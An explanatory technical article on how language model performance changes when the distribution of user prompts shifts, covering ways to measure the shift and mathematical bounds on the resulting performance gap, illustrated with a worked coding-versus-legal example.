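# Measuring and bounding how language model performance changes when prompts shift

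## What it means for prompts to shift

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and generates text in reply. Its developers train it on one collection of text and test it on another, and users send it a third after its release. Prompt distribution shift is a difference between such collections. A score measured on one collection may not hold on another. Researchers have proposed ways to measure the difference and use it to predict the change in performance or set a guaranteed limit on it.

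Such shifts appear in chatbot usage records. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that writing tasks fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Usage also differs by country. Among conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found the most personal writing in Nigeria, the most translation in Pakistan and the least programming in Brazil. If a developer tested a model on an earlier mix of prompts, or on one country's mix, the average score reflects different proportions from those the model now receives.

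### Performance as an average over prompts

A prompt distribution gives the probability that a model receives each possible prompt in a given setting. Comparing two settings requires a distribution for each. The source distribution, P, covers the prompts a model was trained or tested on. The target distribution, Q, covers the prompts it receives in use, or a later test set that stands in for them.

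Performance needs a number too. A grader gives each answer a loss, which is higher for worse answers. If the grader only marks answers right or wrong, the loss is 0 or 1, and the average loss is one minus the accuracy. The same model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions, and graders can disagree, so what attaches to a prompt x is an expected loss, L(x). Performance on P is the average of these, with each prompt counted according to its probability:

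average loss on P = Σ P(x) · L(x)

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call this kind of average the true risk and distinguish it from the empirical risk, which is the average over the graded examples someone has. With enough examples drawn from P, the empirical risk approaches the true risk for P, but adding more examples from P does not make it an estimate of the true risk for Q.

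Suppose P is 80% coding prompts and 20% legal prompts, while Q is 40% coding and 60% legal. The model answers 90% of coding prompts correctly and 60% of legal ones. Its average accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 on P and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 on Q. The performance gap, meaning the same model's average loss on Q minus its average loss on P, is therefore 0.28 − 0.16 = 0.12. The model's accuracy on each type of prompt is the same in P and Q, so the gap comes entirely from the larger share of legal prompts in Q.

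### Which training distribution?

The phrase "training distribution" is ambiguous for a modern language model, because developers train in stages and change the data at each one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages for a family of models whose data was released in full. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from ordinary documents. The next stage used 100 billion tokens, with more emphasis on code, mathematics and general knowledge, and already included some instructions with answers. The developers then trained the models on long documents, on prompts paired with model answers (instruction tuning), and on better and worse answers to the same prompt (preference tuning). Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones.

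A user's question about tenancy law resembles a lot of pretraining text but nothing in a reinforcement-learning set of mathematics problems, so whether it counts as a shift depends on which training stage supplies P. Shifts from pretraining text are also hard to identify because hardly any input is certain to be new. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by starting with a toy case, a model trained from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors. It then adds typing errors to the test stories, so we can be confident that these inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

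The smaller, later collections still matter, because the choice of prompts can help determine whether training improves a model or harms it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) write the goal of reinforcement learning as maximising the expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, averaged over prompts drawn from a dataset. They also trained models on random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is right. On a narrow set of prompts (100 mathematics problems, in one case), such training can strengthen correct answers that the model already tends to give, and so raise its score in that domain. On a broad set of 10,000 prompts, it made the model's output more random and its capabilities worse.

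For many practical purposes, P is the test set rather than the training data, because the score was measured on the test set. Test sets can differ widely from the use they are meant to represent. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with real conversations and found that the benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users ask for broader, applied knowledge and structured explanations. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, treats matching the intended use as a separate requirement from sample size. A test may have enough prompts to separate signal from noise and still draw them from the wrong distribution.

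The choice of P depends on the decision at hand. Someone who wants to know whether a published score will hold up in use should take the test prompts as P, while someone deciding whether to pay for new training data should take the training prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) defines shift relative to training prompts, specifically those used in instruction tuning.

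### When the mix changes and when the right answer changes

The coding and legal example is a covariate shift, in which the mix of prompts changes but the expected loss on any given prompt stays the same. Under concept shift, what counts as a good answer to the same prompt changes. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) calls this label shift and gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. Both kinds of shift can happen at once.

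Language models are subject to forms of concept shift that mostly did not affect older classifiers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists changes in laws, tools, programming interfaces and the judges that score answers as examples. A prompt asking how much notice a landlord must give has a new correct answer once the legislature changes the required notice period. Replacing the judge can change the loss even when the prompt, the model and its answer stay the same.

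Whether a shift is a concept shift or a covariate shift depends on what counts as the prompt. Hupkes and colleagues point out that adding an indicator of the domain to the input can turn a concept shift into a covariate shift. If the landlord question includes the date and jurisdiction, a change in the law becomes a change in which prompts arrive. Conversely, describing prompts too coarsely can make a covariate shift look like a concept shift. Suppose a developer records only the topic, and legal prompts are mostly requests for definitions in P but mostly contract reviews in Q. Accuracy on legal prompts falls as if the losses had changed, although no individual prompt has a new right answer. The figure of 0.6 holds in Q only if the mix of prompts within the legal category stays the same.

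### Splitting the gap, and the need for overlap

If some of the losses do change, write L(x) for the expected loss on a prompt in the source setting and L′(x) for the loss on the same prompt in the target setting. The performance gap then splits into two sums:

gap = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · L(x) + Σ Q(x) · [L′(x) − L(x)]

The left sum is the part of the gap due to the new mix, with every loss held at its old value, and the right sum is the part due to changed losses on the same prompts. If the law changes in the running example and legal accuracy under Q drops from 0.6 to 0.5, average accuracy on Q falls to 0.66 and the gap grows to 0.18. The new mix accounts for 0.12 of that gap, and the changed losses account for the other 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

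This only works where L(x) exists, so every prompt possible under Q must also be possible under P. This condition is called overlap. Suppose Q had instead been 40% coding, 50% legal and 10% medical. The coding and legal prompts would contribute 0.66 to average accuracy. The medical prompts, which never occur under P, could contribute anything from 0 to 0.1, so the average could be anywhere between 0.66 and 0.76. Grading more coding and legal answers would not narrow that range. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase there. Its training data are equally consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral.

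Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with partial overlap by comparing losses only on inputs common to both settings. They build a shared distribution whose weight on each input is proportional to P(x)Q(x) / (P(x) + Q(x)), so it is large only where both P and Q are large. The gap then breaks up into a move from P to the shared mix, a change of losses on the shared mix, and a move from there to Q. In the running example the shared mix comes out at 64% coding and 36% legal. The same gap of 0.18 divides differently according to the mix on which one compares the old and new losses:

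| Mix on which losses are compared | Due to the mix | Due to changed losses |
|---|---|---|
| P (20% legal) | 0.160 | 0.020 |
| Shared (36% legal) | 0.144 | 0.036 |
| Q (60% legal) | 0.120 | 0.060 |

The total depends only on the model and the two settings, but how it is divided is partly a convention. Here the share attributed to the change in the law triples from the top row to the bottom. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions depended little on their formula for the shared mix, but a precise percentage attributed to "concept shift" deserves some suspicion.

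Even a rough division is useful because the remedies differ. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a model trained to predict employment in West Virginia falls from 70% to 61% accuracy when applied in Maryland. If Maryland just has more of the kinds of people the model already predicted poorly, reweighting the training data may help. If people with the same characteristics have different chances of being employed there, the developer probably needs new labels or additional features.

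### The performance gap and the oracle gap

A model can do worse on Q simply because Q is harder. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts found in real data, gives the example of a model that detects wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Densely planted wheat is harder to detect, so if the North American fields are denser, accuracy will be lower there even for a model trained only on North American fields.

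The oracle gap removes this effect. It is how much worse a model trained on P does on Q than a model trained on data from Q. In the original example, suppose a second model, trained on prompts in Q's proportions, also scores 0.9 on coding and 0.6 on law. Both models average 0.72 on Q, so the oracle gap is zero, while the performance gap is 0.12. Users see a lower average, but retraining on their prompts would not raise it. The performance gap can also be zero when the oracle gap is not. If a model averages 0.84 on both P and Q, and one trained on Q reaches 0.95 on Q, the oracle gap is 0.11.

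Measuring the oracle gap takes a lot of labelled data from Q, which is usually missing. *WILDS* never had enough for the clean comparison, so in some cases, including wheat, it used a model trained on a mixture of source and target data. The mixed-data wheat model scored 63.3% on the North American images, while the model trained without them scored 49.6%, so the shortfall cannot be due only to those images being harder. Seegmiller and Preum also measure against an oracle, by having a judge model choose between the answers of a model tuned on P and a model tuned on Q. The model tuned on P could lose most of these comparisons even if its average quality had not fallen.

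### Working from samples

Unlike the example, real text doesn't come in two kinds of prompt with known proportions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens, so nearly all of them will never occur, and many of those that do will occur only once. We can therefore learn almost nothing about an exact prompt's probability by counting how often it appears in a log. Seegmiller and Preum note that language has no known true distribution to compare against, and they work from samples of 1,000 prompts on each side of the comparison.

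The training data is often unavailable. Plaut observes that most developers do not publish theirs, and Hupkes and colleagues found many studies that assume a shift between training and test data without verifying it, in some cases because the researchers had no access to the training set. Q can also change while someone samples it. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a model's outputs influence its users, who then adapt their prompts, so releasing a model can change the distribution of prompts it receives.

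The remaining option is to replace the full distribution with something that can be estimated reliably from a sample, such as the share of prompts on each topic, the positions of prompts in a numerical space, or the probability that a language model assigns to each prompt. Each of these proxies discards information that the loss may depend on.

A developer usually has to estimate or bound average loss on Q before its answers are graded, using graded answers to prompts from P, a log of ungraded prompts from Q, and the model itself. Standard learning theory gives little help. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the theory's main results concern training and test data from the same distribution, and that no general guarantee exists once the two differ. Any estimate or bound therefore rests on an added assumption about how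 P and Q are related. The developer can compare the two sets of prompts, reweight the graded ones to match Q, or look at the model's answers on Q and perhaps pay to have a few of them graded. In the coding and legal example, counting topics in the log is enough to predict 0.72 without grading any new answers, as long as accuracy within each topic has stayed the same, which nobody can check from the ungraded prompts alone.

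## Measuring how far apart two sets of prompts are

A developer can compare the two sets of prompts without any grades, so the comparison can be done as soon as people start using a model. The developer samples prompts from the source and the target, computes a number for how different the samples are, and treats a large number as a warning that the old score may no longer hold. Seegmiller and Preum prefer measures that don't require any labels, even for topic or toxicity, because prompts may change in ways that nobody thought to label.

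The coding and legal example is small enough to work out most of these measures by hand. P is 80% coding and 20% legal prompts, and Q is 40% coding and 60% legal.

### Word frequencies

The simplest measures compare how often things occur. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · ln[Q(x) / P(x)]

In the example, the KL divergence is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.382 nats. Base-2 logarithms would give the result in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Swapping P and Q gives 0.335 nats, so the KL divergence is not symmetric. It is also infinite if Q contains anything that P lacks, which in real text can be a single unusual surname.

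The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems. It compares each distribution with an even mixture of the two, which in the example is 60% coding and 40% legal:

- from P to the mixture: 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.0915
- from Q to the mixture: 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.0811

The average of the two is 0.086 nats. The scale runs from 0, for identical distributions, to ln 2 (0.693 nats, or one bit), for distributions that do not overlap.

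To compare sets of real prompts, researchers usually count words or runs of n consecutive words (n-grams). In *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023) compute the KL divergence between the n-gram frequencies of a test set and those of a pretraining corpus. Longer n-grams preserve some of the word order, but most of them occur once or never. Researchers therefore have to choose a small probability for each n-gram missing from the corpus, and the divergence depends on that choice.

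Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, count only single words for this reason. They also count whole words rather than tokens, since the way a tokenizer happens to cut up a text can look like a difference between texts. Their measure is the unigram cross-entropy:

−Σ Q(w) · log P(w) = H(Q) + KL(Q‖P)

Here w is a word, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how varied its vocabulary is. H(Q) does not depend on P, so for a single benchmark the cross-entropy ranks training corpora in the same order as the KL divergence. The cross-entropy is less suited to comparing two benchmarks, because a more varied vocabulary raises it even when the corpus matches the benchmark well. Missing words hardly matter here because corpora of billions of tokens contain nearly every word in the benchmarks, but they matter more with a sample of 1,000 prompts, which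 is too small to have that coverage.

Kim and colleagues trained models from scratch on four corpora and found that, for each of ten benchmarks, corpora with lower cross-entropy to the benchmark gave higher accuracy. The corpora differ in much besides vocabulary, so the researchers also filtered a single corpus, keeping the documents whose words best matched seven benchmarks. Accuracy on those seven rose by about 14 percentage points for each bit of reduction in cross-entropy. Accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no trend.

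Seegmiller and Preum measure overlap with BLEU, a score from machine translation. BLEU takes the fraction of words in one set of texts that also occur in the other, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and computes the geometric mean of the four fractions, with a penalty if the first set is shorter. The result lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means more shift. If the target prompt is "write a letter to my landlord" and the source prompt is "write a function to sort a list", three of the target's six words match (write, a, to) and so does one of its five pairs, but no run of three or four words does, so the score is zero. Large pools of prompts share enough four-word phrases to score above zero, but much of what they share is stock phrasing like "write a", which has little to do with whether a model can do the task.

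### Distances between embeddings

"How do I end my tenancy?" and "Can I get out of my lease?" have few words in common but ask for nearly the same thing. An embedding model would place them close together because it turns each text into a vector that depends on meaning as well as wording. Each set of prompts becomes a set of points, and we can compare two sets of prompts by comparing their points.

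The crudest way is to average each cloud and measure the distance between the averages. This ignores how spread out each cloud is, so the averages might coincide even if one company's users ask only mid-level programming questions and another's ask a mix of beginner and expert ones.

The Fréchet distance includes some of the spread. It fits a Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to each cloud, with mean μ and covariance matrix S, and its square is

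‖μ_P − μ_Q‖² + trace(S_P + S_Q − 2(S_P S_Q)^½)

Suppose an embedding puts every coding prompt at 0 and every legal prompt at 1 on a line, and legal prompts make up 20% of one set and 60% of the other. The means are 0.2 and 0.6 and the variances are 0.16 and 0.24, so the squared Fréchet distance is 0.168, of which 0.16 comes from the difference in means. The distance is zero for any two sets with the same mean and covariance, even if their distributions have different shapes. The covariances are also hard to estimate, because an embedding with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million of them and a typical comparison uses about a thousand prompts.

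The Wasserstein distance makes no assumption about shape. It is the smallest average distance that the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. In the example, 40% of the prompts have to move from 0 to 1, so the distance is 0.4. Ilievski and colleagues list it next to the KL divergence as a standard way to estimate a shift between training and test data. It is less useful for text because points in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly all far apart, so two random samples from the same collection can have a large Wasserstein distance unless they are enormous.

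Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of prompts using a kernel, a function that is large for similar prompts and small for dissimilar ones. Squared MMD is the average similarity of two source prompts, plus the average similarity of two target prompts, minus twice the average similarity of a source prompt and a target prompt. If the kernel is 1 for prompts on the same topic and 0 otherwise, each average is the probability that two random prompts share a topic. That probability is 0.68 for two source prompts, 0.52 for two target prompts, and 0.44 for one of each, so squared MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32. With 1,000 prompts on each side, the calculation needs about two million comparisons, which take little compute once the embeddings exist. The choice of kernel matters because similarity can fall off so fast that every prompt looks unlike every other, or so slowly that they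 all look alike.

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed their measure to compare machine-written text with human writing, but it works on any two sets of texts. The steps are:

1. Embed every text in both samples.
2. Pool the embeddings and sort them into clusters (500 by default), then count what share of each sample falls in each cluster. This turns two clouds into two histograms.
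3. Mix the histograms in every proportion, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, with λ running from 0 to 1.
4. For each mixture, compute KL(Q‖R) and KL(P‖R), multiply each by −c (c is 5 by default), exponentiate, and plot the pair as a point.
5. Take the area under the curve that the points trace.

A score of 1 means the histograms are identical, and lower scores mean more shift. If coding and legal prompts form one cluster each, the even mixture gives the point (0.667, 0.633), and the area under the whole curve is about 0.74. The constant c is chosen for convenience, but the score depends heavily on it. With c = 1, the same two histograms score 0.98 instead of 0.74. At the default value of c, two sets that share no cluster score about 0.004.

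Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE ranked text generators in almost the same order with two different embedding models (a rank correlation of 0.993) and with anywhere from 100 to 5,000 clusters. They note that the scores themselves can change, so MAUVE scores from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same settings.

Different embedding-based measures can give opposite results on whether two sets of texts are getting closer or further apart. When Pillutla and colleagues had models write longer and longer texts, the texts got further from human writing as measured by MAUVE, which fits the known tendency of such models to ramble, but closer to it as measured by the Fréchet distance.

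### Depth and the Δ-score

Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, instead compare sets using how typical each text is of a collection. The depth of a text in P is 2 minus its average distance from the texts in P, so the most central texts have the greatest depth. Their measure, which they later renamed the Δ-score, is the probability that a random target prompt from Q is at least as deep in P as a random source prompt from P. A value of 0.5 means that target prompts are as typical of P as P's own prompts are, and lower values mean more shift. A rank sum test checks whether the score is too far below 0.5 to be explained by chance.

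In the coding and legal example, if the distance between prompts is 0 within a topic and 1 across topics, coding prompts have a depth of 1.8 in P and legal prompts have a depth of 1.2. With ties counted as half, the Δ-score is 0.30.

Now suppose the legal users leave and Q becomes 100% coding. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.075, not much below the 0.086 of the original example. But the Δ-score rises to 0.6, because coding prompts were already the typical ones. The test flags only scores below 0.5, so it would miss this shift. The Δ-score depends on which set is the reference, and reversing the roles gives 0.4 for the same pair. Missing the shift may be acceptable to someone concerned only about unfamiliar prompts, since the remaining prompts are the most typical ones. Someone who wants to detect every change would need to compute the score in both directions.

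### Perplexity and classifiers

The remaining measures use a model to compare the two sets. Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average negative log-probability per token, so it is high when the model assigns low probability to the text's tokens. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) fine-tune a model on source prompts and then compute its perplexity on target prompts.

The logarithm of perplexity is a cross-entropy, so like Kim and colleagues' measure, it mixes distance with variety. If the task is only to predict the topic of the next prompt, a model that has learned P perfectly has a perplexity of 1.65 on P and 2.87 on Q. Part of that rise is unrelated to the model's training. Q is closer to an even split, so even a perfect model of Q would have a perplexity of 1.96. If the target becomes all coding, the first model's perplexity drops to 1.25, below its value on the source. Perplexity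 can also be lower on the target when target prompts are more formulaic than source prompts.

A classifier gives a more direct comparison. Take equal numbers of source and target prompts, label each with its origin, train a classifier on some of them and measure its error rate e on the rest. The proxy A-distance is

2(1 − 2e)

A classifier that can only guess has an error of 0.5, which gives a distance of 0. A perfect classifier gives a distance of 2, and an error of 0.2 gives 1.2. In the example, the best rule based on topic alone labels every coding prompt as source and every legal prompt as target. It mislabels 20% of the source prompts and 40% of the target prompts, so its error e is 0.3 and the distance is 0.8.

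A better classifier yields a larger distance for the same prompts. It may also detect a difference that doesn't matter. If an app update put curly quotation marks into every target prompt, the classifier's error would fall to zero and the distance would rise to its maximum, though most answers would be as good as before. Another drawback is that every comparison requires fine-tuning a separate model, as Pillutla and colleagues point out. In their tests, MAUVE needed no such training, and its rank correlation with the accuracy of trained classifiers was 0.96 on news and 0.89 on stories.

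The values for the running example look like this side by side:

| Measure | Range | More shift | Symmetric | Example | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, Q from P | 0 to infinity | higher | no | 0.382 | units counted, treatment of missing items |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0 to 0.693 nats | higher | yes | 0.086 | units counted |
| BLEU | 0 to 1 | lower | no | – | exact wording |
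| Squared Fréchet distance | 0 upwards | higher | yes | 0.168 | embedding |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 upwards | higher | yes | 0.4 | embedding |
| Squared MMD | 0 upwards | higher | yes | 0.32 | embedding, kernel |
| MAUVE | 0 to 1 | lower | yes | 0.74 | embedding, clusters, constant c |
| Δ-score | 0 to 1 | lower, below 0.5 | no | 0.30 | embedding |
| Perplexity | 1 to infinity | higher | no | 2.87 | language model |
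| Proxy A-distance | 0 to 2 | higher | yes | 0.8 | classifier |

Every row describes the same shift, with the simplest possible embedding and a classifier that uses only topic.

The measured distance depends on the embedding, which is a problem in practice. Seegmiller and Preum embed prompts by averaging the final-layer activations of the model under test, to avoid introducing another model's biases, but the distance then changes with the model. When they compared earlier with later prompts, the average Δ-score on the same prompts was 0.50 with Llama3-8B embeddings, which means essentially no shift, and 0.42 with Qwen2.5-7B embeddings. MAUVE varied less, at 0.51 and 0.54 respectively.

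Word counts take by far the least computation. With them, Kim and colleagues could score billions of documents in a single pass. Yauney and colleagues compared test examples with entire pretraining corpora by embedding everything, and the computation this required limited how many test sets they could include.

### How large is large?

Two random samples from the same collection of prompts are never identical, so nearly every measure gives some distance, called the noise floor, even when there is no shift. One can estimate the noise floor by repeatedly drawing two random samples from that collection, each of the size used in the real comparison, and computing the distance between them. A real shift should give a distance well above these values.

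The divergence that chance alone produces can be large when the prompts are sorted into many clusters. With 1,000 prompts per set and two topics, it is about 0.00025 nats of Jensen-Shannon divergence, far below the 0.086 in the example. With the same number of prompts and 500 equally common clusters, it is about 0.15 nats, which is more than the example's 0.086. A fine-grained histogram therefore needs many more prompts than a coarse one. The classifier has the same problem on a smaller scale. With 200 held-out prompts, an error rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.035, so the proxy A-distance can easily differ from zero by 0.14 through chance alone.

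In a 2023 simulation, Seegmiller and Preum compared 5,000 human-written texts with 5,000 synthetic ones, which gave a Δ-score of 0.412, and then repeatedly estimated that score from smaller samples. With 500 texts from each set, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.009, about a tenth of the distance from 0.412 to 0.5.

Their study of user prompts includes a proper floor. They drew 72 random pairs of samples from one large collection of English chatbot prompts and computed four measures on each pair:

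| Measure | Value with no shift | Average over random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 1 | 0.96 |
| Δ-score | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| BLEU | – | 0.57 |
| Perplexity | – | 0.0086 |

Random samples of the same prompts reach a BLEU score of only 0.57, so a score of 0.5 is a smaller loss of overlap than it seems on a scale that ends at 1. The reported perplexities are below 1, which Seegmiller and Preum's formula cannot produce, so at best they are comparable with one another. If they are, the average for shifts between groups of users is lower than the value for random samples, and perplexity failed to detect a shift that the other three measures detected. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the model's vast pretraining lowers its perplexity on shifted prompts. More formulaic prompts in some groups could also lower it.

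The floor also depends on how one draws the random samples. Some people send the same template repeatedly with small changes. Splitting by prompt then puts near-copies on both sides, which makes the samples look more alike than samples from different people would. A developer who wants to know whether new users differ from old ones will usually get a higher and fairer floor by putting all of a user's prompts on the same side.

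A distance above the floor shows only that the two sets differ. With enough prompts, any difference will exceed the floor, including the curly quotation marks. Comparing the distance with a familiar difference helps in judging its size. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) does this for pretraining text, because distances between average embeddings are hard to interpret in absolute terms. Over the years, the average embedding within a single corpus moved about as far as the distance between two separate corpora, DCLM and Nemotron, in 2013. A developer could similarly check whether this year's log of prompts differs from last year's by as much as the programming questions differ from the legal ones.

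### Vocabulary, structure and meaning

A single distance doesn't show what kind of change produced it. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) separate the difference into three parts and compute each by comparing one new text at a time with the training set.

Vocabulary drift is the cross-entropy of a text's content words (such as nouns, verbs and adjectives) under their frequencies in the training set. "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" are far apart on this measure despite their similar meaning. Structural drift is based on how predictable each word's part of speech is from those of the four preceding words, given the patterns in the training set. Semantic drift is meant to detect words whose meaning changes between texts, as when "sick" is praise in one set and a medical complaint in another. It uses the average distance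 between each content word's embedding in the new text and that word's embeddings in the training set. The three measures are somewhat correlated, with coefficients between 0.10 and 0.50.

Chang and colleagues then tested whether these numbers predict performance. They fine-tuned a small language model, RoBERTa, to tell positive from negative product reviews, and separately to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used graded examples from the training domain to fit a regression that takes the three drift values and predicts the probability that the model gets an example right. They applied the regression to a new domain without using that domain's grades, and averaged the probabilities to predict the model's accuracy there.

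The natural baseline is to assume that accuracy does not change. The figures below give each method's error as a percentage of the error from that assumption, so anything above 100% is worse than doing nothing:

| Method | Reviews, new product types | Reviews, later years | Sentence pairs, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary, structure and meaning together | 52% | 85% | 81% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence of token frequencies | 98% | 106% | 119% |
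| Distance between fine-tuned embeddings | 82% | 237% | 142% |

The three-part measure predicts best, but the changes it had to predict were small. Average accuracy fell by 1.0, 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points in the three settings, and in many cases it rose. Nearly halving the error therefore brings the prediction at most about one percentage point closer on a typical pair of domains. The comparison also puts the Jensen-Shannon divergence at a disadvantage, because Chang and colleagues computed it for single texts, where each distribution is estimated from only a handful of words.

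The embedding distance predicted accuracy poorly but was by far the best at identifying which individual examples the model would get wrong. Given one example the model got right and one it got wrong, the embedding distance ranked them correctly 82%, 83% and 68% of the time in the three settings, compared with 60%, 60% and 53% for the three-part measure and 50% for guessing. In one case, a model trained on telephone conversations was tested on fiction, and its accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.1%. The three-part measure predicted the new accuracy to within 0.9 points. The embedding distance was off by 7.2 points but ranked the examples much better.

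These results are compatible because ranking prompts only requires the distances to be in the right order, while predicting accuracy also requires a distance of a given size to correspond to the same accuracy in the new domain as in the old. A ranking is enough for developers who want to send doubtful prompts to a human reviewer, but those who want to know whether an average score still holds need the predicted accuracy. All of this evidence comes from classification with a model far smaller than current chatbots, and Chang and colleagues leave open how to measure drift when the output is text.

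### Describing the change in words

Even with three numbers, a developer can't see what users have started asking for. *What's the Difference?* (2025) describes a tool that searches two sets of texts for patterns of tokens that are common in one and rare in the other, and shows them to the user. To test the tool on a difference they already knew, the researchers generated many texts from one prompt, split them in half at random and altered the halves, for example by changing the gender of the pronouns. The texts still varied in other ways, but the alteration was the only systematic difference between the halves, so a good method should find it and little else. The tool is meant for comparing model outputs before and after a change. It can also be run on user prompts, though it may not work as well on short, messy ones.

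Seegmiller and Preum did the same job by hand for user prompts. They used depth to choose 90 pairs, each with a source prompt from the most typical 10% and a target prompt from the 10% least typical of the source, and wrote down how the two differed. Later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions, while earlier ones were more casual. They rightly present these differences as ideas for further study, because some of the contrast comes from how they picked the pairs. A collection's most typical prompts will differ from its least typical ones even if nothing has shifted. Choosing pairs in the same way from two random samples of one collection would show how much of the contrast comes from the selection.

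## Bounding the change from a distance

A distance between two sets of prompts limits the performance gap only in combination with some fact about the losses. The weakest useful fact is that every loss lies between 0 and 1. If the shift is also a covariate shift, only the part of the gap due to the new mix remains:

gap = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · L(x)

A prompt that is more common in Q than in P adds the most to this sum when its loss is 1. A prompt that is less common in Q has a negative difference, so it reduces the sum least when its loss is 0. The gap therefore cannot exceed the sum of the positive differences, which is the total variation distance:

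gap ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|

This distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. By the same reasoning, the gap cannot be lower than −TV(P, Q).

In the coding and legal example, 40% of the probability moves from coding to legal prompts, so the gap is at most 0.40. Accuracy on P was 0.84, so accuracy on Q could be anything from 0.44 to 1. It is actually 0.72, a gap of 0.12. The distance alone cannot give a better limit, because a model that got every coding prompt right and every legal prompt wrong would have a gap of exactly 0.40. By the same argument, when all losses lie in a known range, the gap is at most the width of that range times the total variation distance. The model in the example has a loss of 0.1 on coding prompts and 0.4 on legal prompts, so the limit is 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, which equals the true gap.

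Developers often have a KL divergence instead. Pinsker's inequality converts it:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL / 2)

*Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) chains the two steps, going from a KL divergence to a total variation distance and then to a difference between averages. In the example, the KL divergence of Q from P is 0.382 nats, which gives a limit of 0.44. The KL divergence of P from Q is 0.335 nats, which gives a limit of 0.41. Total variation is symmetric, so both limits are valid and a developer can use the smaller one.

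Pinsker's limit reaches 1 at a divergence of 2 nats, and from there on it rules nothing out. Long texts quickly reach that divergence because KL divergence adds up over tokens. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a limit for two versions of a model that continue the same prompt. If the KL divergence between their next-token distributions averages at most δ nats at each step, the total variation distance between their texts after t tokens is at most √(tδ/2). With δ = 0.02, this limit reaches 1 after 100 tokens. Another conversion, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, gives a limit below 1 for any finite divergence, but that limit is already 0.93 at 2 nats.

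### Adding information about the losses

The chi-square version takes into account how much the losses vary. Subtracting the source average m from every loss does not change the gap, because the differences Q(x) − P(x) sum to zero. The gap is therefore

Σ P(x) · [(Q(x) − P(x)) / P(x)] · [L(x) − m]

and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|gap| ≤ √χ² · √(variance of the loss under P), where χ² = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

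In the example, χ² is 0.16/0.8 + 0.16/0.2 = 1, so the limit equals the standard deviation of the loss. The size of the limit depends on what the developer knows. A developer with only a list of right-or-wrong grades that average 0.16 would compute a variance of 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134 and a limit of 0.37. If the developer knows the accuracy on each type of prompt, the losses are 0.1 and 0.4 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a variance of 0.0144 and a limit of exactly 0.12.

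Almost nine-tenths of the variance in the grades comes from the model getting some prompts of a type right and others of the same type wrong. In the example, the mix of prompts within each type stays the same, so this variation doesn't add to the gap. But a developer with only a list of grades can't rule out that Q contains more of the prompts the model gets wrong.

The exact match also depends on having only two prompt types. The gap equals the limit only when the loss is a linear function of the ratio Q(x)/P(x), which is always true with two types but rarely with more. For example, suppose P is 40% Python, 40% SQL and 20% legal prompts, with losses of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.4 respectively, and Q is 30% Python, 10% SQL and 60% legal. The gap is then 0.11 and the limit is 0.13.

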